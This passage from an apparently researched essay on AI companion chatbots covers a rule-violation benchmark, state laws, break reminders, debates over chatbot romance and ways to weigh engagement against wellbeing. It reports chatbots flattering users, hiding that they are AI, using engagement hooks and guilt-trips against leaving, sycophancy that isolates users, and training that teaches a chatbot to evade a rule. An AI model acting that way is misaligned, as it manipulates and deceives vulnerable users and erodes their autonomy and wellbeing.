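The researchers drew realistic messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They took the opening messages of 1.44 million English conversations, and a small model classed about 561,000 of them as casual chat. Three models, each more capable than the last, then filtered these for openings where ChatGPT's reply had broken the code. This left 1,047 candidates, and removing duplicates reduced them to 322.

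They added 647 messages by having models rewrite real ones to make violations more likely. The rewrites are convincing. When seven people tried to pick the real message from pairs of real and rewritten ones, they were right only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Each of the 3,147 checks paired a message with one rule. ChatGPT or one of three older models had broken that rule when answering the message, or the researchers had rewritten the message to provoke that violation. Each of the 26 models then answered every message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the reply broke each rule paired with that message.

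| Model | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.9% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% |

A model's overall score can be a poor guide to how well it follows a particular rule. Grok 4.7 failed to make clear that it was an AI in 53% of the disclosure checks, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though Claude broke more than twice as many rules overall. Disclosure also improved least in the newest models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 16 percentage points worse at it than its predecessor. A company that followed only the overall score could release a model that scores better but has become worse at disclosure, the rule that most legislatures have adopted.

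More reasoning didn't help Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 30.8% of the checks without extended thinking and 30.9% with the largest allowance. The models can probably follow the code, but companies have not trained them to do so consistently.

#### Longer conversations and other tests

Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT had followed the rules at first but broken at least one later. Grok 4.7 again did best, failing 20.1% of the checks. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to eleventh and fourteenth, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more. A good first reply is therefore only partial evidence that the fifth will be good, and much weaker evidence about the five-hundredth.

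The benchmark also gave the models no written instructions. A companion app usually instructs the model to play a character, who may be needy or claim to be human, so the same model could behave much worse there.

Liao and colleagues' crisis tests cover part of this gap, because they included companion apps and ran for longer. They also show that following a social code is different from handling an emergency. Grok 4.3 failed about 42% of EUDAIMONIA's checks on real messages, not far above Claude Opus 4.6's 37%, but it caused sustained harm in most of the crisis tests' simulated conversations with suicidal users.

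#### Can a machine enforce the rules?

In a second study of the judge's reliability, pairs of people agreed with each other on 86.7% of 180 replies, and the judge agreed with them 82.2% of the time. That makes the judge good enough for ranking models but much less adequate for blocking replies in a live app.

Suppose one reply in 100 breaks a rule, and an automatic judge is right 82% of the time, both about replies that break the rule and about those that don't. Out of 10,000 replies, it would correctly flag 82 and wrongly flag 1,782. If the company blocked everything the judge flagged, more than nine out of ten blocked replies would not have broken the rule.

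Flattery is especially hard for software to identify. People agreed with each other about it 90% of the time, but the automated judge agreed with them only 70% of the time. New York's new law forbids flattering minors but doesn't define flattery, and California forbids praise "disproportionate to the context". People can probably apply these rules fairly well, but companies will mostly have to rely on software to do it.

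The results also depend on wording. When the researchers paraphrased 18 messages without changing their meaning, the verdict changed in 22% of comparisons, and in 39% of those about engagement hooks. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. But a company that tests one wording of a goodbye can't assume the chatbot will handle other wordings properly.

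Huang and colleagues note that a violation is a behaviour linked to risk, and that their test doesn't measure harm to users. A model with a perfect score could still be useless company or leave its users lonelier.

### What the rules leave open

A company that follows every rule still has to choose between versions of its chatbot, and if it chooses by engagement, it will tend to favour whichever tactics for prolonging conversations the rules permit. For example, "one more thing before you go" was the most effective tactic in the farewell study, and nothing in the New York and California laws forbids using it on adults. It is unclear whether using it on children in California would count as discouraging a break.

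Huang and colleagues' code forbids such cliffhangers, so it is possible to write a rule against them. New York's attorney general can also ban more features without a new statute, as long as those features simulate companionship or deceive minors. But a company can test a hundred hooks in a month, and it will know which ones work long before an official hears about them. Training can also teach a chatbot to get around a rule without anyone intending it, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot.

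Legislators can respond with broader rules, but those are hard to follow. *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026), written for a technology trade association, objected that New York's definitions were vague and subjective and would discourage beneficial AI for young people. The association has an interest in weaker rules, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum made a similar criticism. She told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that several categories leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, some companies will probably exclude teenagers or make their chatbots curt with them.

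Defenders of rules can reply that a rule doesn't have to prevent every trick to be worth having. A ban on telling children to keep secrets from their parents is useful even if the company finds other ways to prolong a chat. They can also rely more on limits that training can't get around. If the company turns off notifications, the chatbot can't learn to send them, whereas it may learn to phrase its requests in ways that no filter recognises.

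#### Harm without a violation

Slow harm is a more serious problem for this position. Suppose Jun, the invented user who stopped seeing his friends, is 15 and lives in California in late 2027. He talks to his companion four times a day for about 21 minutes each, or 84 minutes in total. He never reaches the one-hour limit for a session or the two-hour limit for a day, and he would never have seen a three-hour reminder either. The chatbot's replies may all have followed the rules too.

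Lower limits would catch Jun, but they would also catch many teenagers who are doing well. The company could instead look for changes, such as a user's chats doubling after he stops mentioning his friends. That requires memory, which New York restricts for minors, and a judgement about whether his life is getting worse. A company that wants to protect Jun therefore has to consider his wellbeing, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

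### Do reminders work?

The most common rule requires reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists five states that require them every three hours for all users, four that do so only for minors, and two that require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gave the reasoning for reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people may know they are talking to an AI but still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts them as they become attached. This claim about how reminders affect feelings is plausible, but most of the available evidence concerns what people know.

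That evidence is discouraging, because people in the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed felt guilt and grief over companions they already knew were artificial. Telling them again would add no information. But the posts can't show whether being interrupted by a reminder would have helped. The study didn't test reminders, and anyone a reminder had put off early would have had little reason to write about their attachment.

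A break prompt may work differently, because it tells users something they may not have noticed, such as how late it is. But it is easy to dismiss, like the helpline message on Character.AI that testers clicked past. Xiaoice's half-hour timeout at least forced a pause. Because the prompt appears only every three hours, few users will ever see it, though the user in the 29-hour Xiaoice session would have seen it nine times.

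Reminders could also hurt some people. A widower might tell his companion chatbot at midnight that nobody else asks about his day, then see a banner saying that he is not talking to a person. He already knew that, and the message may only make him feel foolish for what he said. Someone in a crisis who has finally confided in a chatbot could take the reminder to mean that no one is listening. A notice at the start of the day is less risky, and one that appears during distress should probably include a way to reach a human being.

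A company with a million users could test most of this by randomly varying the timing and wording of its app's reminders, then comparing how soon people stop chatting, how they sleep and how lonely they feel a month later. The laws don't require such a comparison. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not whether anyone called. Under Adam's Law, companies must test by 2028 whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The audits will cover companies' own tests of whether their safeguards work, but the full reports will be confidential once the attorney general has them, and the public will see only a summary.

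## Where the positions part

A large trial might find that break reminders cut average evening use of a companion chatbot from two hours to one, annoy most users and leave their loneliness unchanged. People could accept these results and still disagree about whether the reminders are a good idea. Some would object that adults had lost an hour of something they enjoyed, while others would be glad that they had the hour for other things. Better data would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because it is partly about who should decide what is good for a user. A company would also need more than data to decide how to combine the targets when the version of its chatbot that does users the most good is the one they use least.

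### Four possible judges

Imagine Daniel is talking to his AI girlfriend at one in the morning. He wants to keep talking, but on Sunday afternoon, when he thinks about his week, he says he would rather be asleep by midnight. The company's designers believe he should be dating, and his state's legislature believes no company should sell an AI girlfriend at all. The chatbot can't satisfy all four of these views.

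People's choices in the moment often differ from what they say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for 806 users and the newest tweets from accounts those users followed. They then asked the users which tweets they wanted to see. The algorithm favoured angrier tweets, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked.

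When the researchers instead ranked the tweets by what users said they valued, anger and hostility to political opponents fell. But the new ranking may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. A companion that followed Daniel's Sunday preferences might likewise stop keeping him up but still flatter him.

### The defence of chatbot romance

On the liberal view, adults may choose their own company without anyone's approval. Kaj Sotala's *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (2023) applies this to AI partners. Sotala discloses that he works for a company that makes coaching chatbots, but says he wouldn't expect anyone to fall in love with them.

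He accepts that a chatbot romance is probably worse than a good human relationship, but it may be much better than an abusive one, or than being alone after giving up on dating. He also doubts that loneliness reliably drives people to find a partner, since very lonely people may be too discouraged to try, or so desperate that they put others off. A chatbot that eases the worst of the loneliness could make rejection less frightening. He compares emotional needs to hunger, since a starving person thinks only about food but can do other things after eating. What users call addiction may therefore be closer to a passing infatuation.

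Sotala answers the objection that a chatbot doesn't understand anyone by arguing that a good listener mostly helps people put their own thoughts into words, and that keeping a journal can help too. This is a fair point, but it limits what he can claim for chatbots, since the students in the UBC trial got no more relief from a chatbot than from writing one sentence a day.

In the LessWrong discussion of *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*, one commenter worried that if many people settle for chatbots, fewer will look for human partners, and dating will get harder for those who still want one. Liberals normally take such effects on others seriously. However, nobody owes strangers their availability for dating, so this seems a weak reason to restrict what people do at home.

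A more damaging criticism in the same discussion is that companies have more reason to build chatbots that keep users hooked than ones that send them off to do other things, and that public anger has not got rid of Facebook or lotteries. Sotala answered that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but that a chatbot's value doesn't depend on how many other people use it, so users can leave a manipulative one for a better one, much as players drop a bad computer game. This answer underestimates how hard it is to leave a companion that holds years of memories and that no other app can reproduce.

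In 2025 Sotala became more pessimistic after seeing thousands of users rave about GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users of a sycophantic chatbot may sincerely believe that it is good for them, unlike the many people who overuse Facebook and know it is bad for them. He compared these chatbot users to communities that hold together despite very poor reasoning. Sycophancy is a serious problem for the liberal case because it affects people's considered judgement as well as their impulses. If Daniel's AI girlfriend has spent a year telling him that his friends don't deserve him, he may still believe it when he thinks it over on Sunday afternoon.

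### The engagement–wellbeing paradox

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) start from the company's interests. They describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to relieve. They concede that a company and its users want the same thing up to a point, because people pay for a service they value. Their interests conflict when deeper attachment keeps people subscribed but makes their lives worse.

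They describe three ways this can happen. Constant affirmation can lead people to rely on a companion to manage their feelings, which makes the companion hard to give up. The company also holds nearly all the power, because it can change the companion's personality or add new charges without asking. And the companion may displace human relationships and the skills those relationships need.

Some of Muldoon and Parke's evidence comes from Replika's advertising, which they say targeted lonely men and people with childhood trauma. They also cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika bringing unwanted sexual content into conversations. This is much stronger evidence of what one company was prepared to do than of what happens to a typical user, and they acknowledge that not everyone is harmed.

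Defenders of companions can reply that many good services have the same conflict of interest. Physiotherapists who charge by the session earn more if a patient's knee never heals. Most still try to heal it because they have professional standards, can lose their licences, and have patients who talk to each other. The conflict is a reason to have such checks, but it doesn't prove that the service is harmful. Companion companies have few of these checks so far, though, and a user's slow withdrawal from his friends is harder to notice than a knee that isn't healing.

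More evidence would help with that part of the dispute. It would help less with Muldoon and Parke's claim that a companion can't meet genuine emotional needs, partly because it has no needs of its own and so gives users nobody to care for. One Replika user called herself "happily retired from human relationships". If she said the same in ten years, that would more or less settle the matter for a liberal. On the critical view, her contentment may be what keeps her from something better, so a survey of her life satisfaction would settle nothing. That seems too easy a way to dismiss her answer. A theory of human needs should not be enough reason to overrule a competent adult who has had ten years to change her mind.

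### Asking people on a Sunday afternoon

For adults, the best judge is probably the user, after reflection. This standard respects Daniel's view of his life without treating every impulse he has at one in the morning as that view. Kirk and colleagues similarly want systems to help people recognise patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse if they knew about them. They would let a companion use evidence and argument to encourage long-term change, if the user wants that.

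People are also fairly good at predicting what they will be glad they chose. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of a film recommendation site, users' guesses about how much they would like a film predicted their later ratings better than all the system's signals combined. A companion could ask Daniel at midnight whether he will be glad tomorrow that he stayed up. However, most users of the site ignored such questions, and those who were surest of their guesses were somewhat too optimistic.

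Letting users choose their own settings is not enough, because few people change them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that on most platforms no more than a few percent of users adjust what their feed shows them. They cite an internal Meta document on hiding like counts, in which 0.72% of users turned the setting on when they had to do it themselves, while 35% left it on when Meta had turned it on for them.

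A company that picks a chatbot's default limits is deciding for many of its users, even if it offers them every option. It could ask a sample of users, outside the chat, what limits they want, and make the most common answer the default. Anyone who disagreed could change it in a few seconds.

Some researchers would give developers a larger role. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that all companions enhance human relationships instead of substituting for them. That is a good default, but applying it to every adult would overrule the woman who is happily retired. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) leaves more to the user, recommending that developers care about people's long-term flourishing but also give them meaningful control over how deep and intense the relationship becomes.

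The state has a better claim to forbid manipulation than to forbid AI romance. Banning chatbots from guilt-tripping users who want to leave protects those users' judgement, whereas banning AI partners for adults replaces their judgement with the state's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by giving people the confidence to act for themselves, but that a companion can also weaken it by encouraging dependence. A regulator can try to prevent that dependence without deciding whether Daniel should have an AI partner.

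### Children and people in crisis

The liberal case is about adults. A 13-year-old's considered judgement is still forming, and a companion she talks to every night may shape it, so her approval is much weaker evidence than an adult's that the companion is good for her. Parents usually judge for a child, but they rarely see these conversations. It isn't safe to leave the judgement to developers either. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) mentions reports that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

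The case for state limits is therefore much stronger for children, though it doesn't support every limit. The same study cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, so a total ban would affect most of them, including many whom the chatbots don't harm. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest a narrower approach, in which designers allow for different wishes about the relationship but never make a companion seem to have feelings that oblige a teenager to stay.

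Judgement also matures gradually, not all at once at eighteen. Chen and Hiniker note that people just over that age are the heaviest users of AI companions, at an age when the drive to form romantic attachments is especially strong. A law needs a fixed age, but a company could keep its more protective defaults for 19-year-olds and let them change the settings.

Even a strict liberal can accept intervention in a crisis. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal philosopher, wrote that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, you may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. By the same reasoning, a chatbot may seek help for a suicidal user even if he hasn't asked for it.

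This permission is temporary. It doesn't entitle the company to redesign his relationships next month, and once he has recovered, he should have a say in what the chatbot does if it happens again.

### Three ways to combine the targets

A company that has settled whose judgement counts may still have to choose between versions of its chatbot that each do well on a different target. Let $\pi$ be a version, or "policy", and let $E$, $W$, $F$ and $V$ be its scores for engagement, wellbeing after six months, fidelity to character and rule violations.

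The company could add the scores up, giving each a weight:

$$\max_{\pi}\; w_E E(\pi) + w_W W(\pi) + w_F F(\pi) - w_V V(\pi)$$

Many recommender systems work this way. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a leaked TikTok formula that adds up predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time, each multiplied by a weight. Facebook once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a thumbs-up, and its own research found that the high weight on the angry emoji led to more misinformation and toxic content.

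Another option is to maximise one target within fixed limits on the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(\pi) \ge W_{\min},\;\; V(\pi) \le V_{\max}$$

Or the company could rank the targets in a strict order of priority. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries use it: the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it in steps. Start with the set of all policies, $\Pi_0$. If $J_1$ is the score on the most important target, $J_2$ the score on the next and so on, each step keeps only the policies close to the best remaining score:

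$$\Pi_{i} = \{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\}$$

The tolerance $\epsilon_i$ sets how close is close enough. Skalse and colleagues point out that a fixed limit requires knowing in advance how safe a system can be, while this method doesn't. For example, a limit of three violations may be impossible to meet, or far too lax if zero is achievable.

#### A worked example

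The table gives invented scores for three versions of a companion. Engagement, wellbeing and fidelity run from 0 to 100. A wellbeing score of 50 means that after six months users are doing as well as similar people without the chatbot. Violations are counted per 1,000 conversations.

| Version | Engagement | Wellbeing | Fidelity | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinger | 95 | 40 | 80 | 6 |
| Actor | 70 | 55 | 90 | 3 |
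| Coach | 45 | 60 | 60 | 1 |

A weighted sum with weights of 0.5 for engagement, 0.3 for wellbeing and 0.2 for fidelity, minus one point per violation, gives the Clinger 69.5, the Actor 66.5 and the Coach 51.5. If the company chose by this score, it would release the Clinger even though it leaves people worse off than having no chatbot, because a weighted sum lets high engagement offset harm. Doubling the weight on wellbeing would put the Actor ahead, 83 to 81.5.

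If the company instead maximises engagement while requiring wellbeing of at least 50 and no more than three violations, it rules out the Clinger and chooses the Actor.

A strict order that starts with violations selects the Coach, even if the Coach would make its users miserable, because the other criteria count only when violations are tied. Tolerances make the order less strict. If the company treats gaps of up to two violations and up to five points of wellbeing as ties, the Actor and the Coach tie on both, and the Actor wins on fidelity.

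#### When the wellbeing measure is noisy

Now suppose the wellbeing scores come from a small survey, so each version's average has a standard error of 10 points, and the other scores are exact. The company would choose as follows.

| Method | With exact scores | With noisy wellbeing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Clinger | Clinger 76%, Actor 24% |
| Fixed limits | Actor | Actor 69%, Coach 26%, none 5% |
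| Strict order, violations first | Coach | Coach 100% |
| Same order, with a tolerance of two violations | Coach | Coach 64%, Actor 36% |

Under fixed limits, only the limit on violations reliably excludes the Clinger. Without it, the Clinger would pass the wellbeing test by luck 16% of the time and would then be selected for its engagement. The company could require stronger evidence, such as 95% confidence that wellbeing is above 50, but with such a small survey it would then reject the helpful Actor about 87% of the time. Surveying more people is a better solution. With four times as many answers, the original limits would select the Actor 84% of the time.

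Noise causes a subtler problem for a weighted sum. Milli, Pierson and Garg prove that, in their model of a recommender system, the best weight for a signal $j$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\text{VF}_j$ is its "value-faithfulness", meaning how much higher the signal tends to be for something the user values more, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of its noise. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the signal should get a quarter of the weight. Cutting the weight on wellbeing from 0.3 to 0.075 in the example increases the Clinger's lead over the Actor from 3 points to 6.4. A careful statistician could therefore end up favouring engagement simply because wellbeing is hard to measure.

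But the formula also requires the company to know whether engagement is value-faithful. Among these three versions it isn't, since engagement rises as wellbeing falls. In Milli, Pierson and Garg's framework, such a signal should get a negative weight. For a real companion, engagement may or may not be value-faithful, and the company would need at least one long trial to find out before it set any weights.

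### Enough engagement

A company could also aim for enough engagement rather than as much as possible. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. In the notation above, the company would maximise $W$ while keeping $E$ at or above some minimum and $V$ within its limit. If an engagement score of 40 is enough to keep the company going, it would choose the Coach. If it needs 60, it would choose the Actor.

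Requiring some minimum level of user retention makes sense, because a companion that everyone abandons can't help anyone. Above that minimum, the company gains nothing under this target by promising users one more thing to keep them from leaving.

Satisficing is easy when choosing between finished versions but harder in training. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier methods for training on priorities of this kind lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They proposed fixes and tested them on benchmark problems much simpler than a conversation.

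The minimum may also rise over time. Investors who have paid for growth will ask why 60 is enough when 70 is possible, and a target won't restrain management for long if management can revise it every quarter.

### What happened when platforms ranked by other signals

Social media companies have tried combining engagement with other aims for years. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Optimising for engagement clearly helps the business, since time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram when they gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020. But engagement alone is not the best way to keep users. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term. Participants generally believed that giving weight to the quality of posts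 also increases retention.

Wellbeing was much harder to change. New rankings typically changed broad measures like this by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change meant to promote meaningful interaction, it found no difference in wellbeing. One platform had more success with narrow aims, such as protecting teenagers from unwanted contact by strangers. A companion company may likewise find it easier to reduce the number of users who feel pressured to stay than to raise average life satisfaction.

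In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested how much engagement a platform would lose by pursuing a social aim. For six months, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using five rankings designed mostly to reduce political hostility. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility between the parties fell slightly. Wellbeing didn't change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

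Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes do more good for society without losing engagement. Some improvements to companions may also barely reduce engagement. But users' slightly worse experiences are a warning that a ranking can do some good for society without pleasing the people who use it.

Changing a companion's target could have much larger effects than changing a feed's, good or bad, because a companion writes every reply itself.

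### Who pays for the conversation

How much engagement a company needs depends largely on how it earns money. With a flat subscription, an extra hour of chat brings in no more revenue and uses computing power. The company only needs subscribers to stay, which it can achieve with a companion that is useful or one that is painful to leave.

Most companion apps are free with paid extras, which gives the companies behind them a reason to deepen users' attachment. Muldoon and Parke describe users receiving voice messages that they had to pay to hear, with a note saying that sending one felt "a bit intimate". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* warns that a company could also make older companions worse so that attached users will pay to upgrade.

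Advertising rewards time much more directly. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times as much from social-media-style advertising. If each session lasts 21 minutes, Mei and Jun, the invented users with the same CPS, chat for 7 and 42 hours a month respectively. At 15 cents an hour, Mei would bring in $1.05 and Jun $6.30. If both paid the same flat subscription instead, Jun would be less profitable.

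Advertising also makes a companion's advice less trustworthy. If a companion says a weekend away might cheer someone up, that person should not have to wonder whether a hotel paid for the suggestion.

A charity, a library or a public health service could offer the Coach without losing revenue, because it earns nothing from long conversations. To keep its funding, it would still have to show that people use the service. Measuring wellbeing might not be any easier for it. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a research news service that sends its unpaid users short weekly surveys, which very few of them answer.

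A public companion would also hold citizens' most intimate conversations, which is a good reason for an independent body to run it and keep the records away from the government. Alternatively, the government could leave the chatbots to private companies and pay them according to how users are doing after six months. The companies would have a reason to recruit people who were going to feel better anyway, so the payment should depend on how users compare with similar people randomly assigned to wait.
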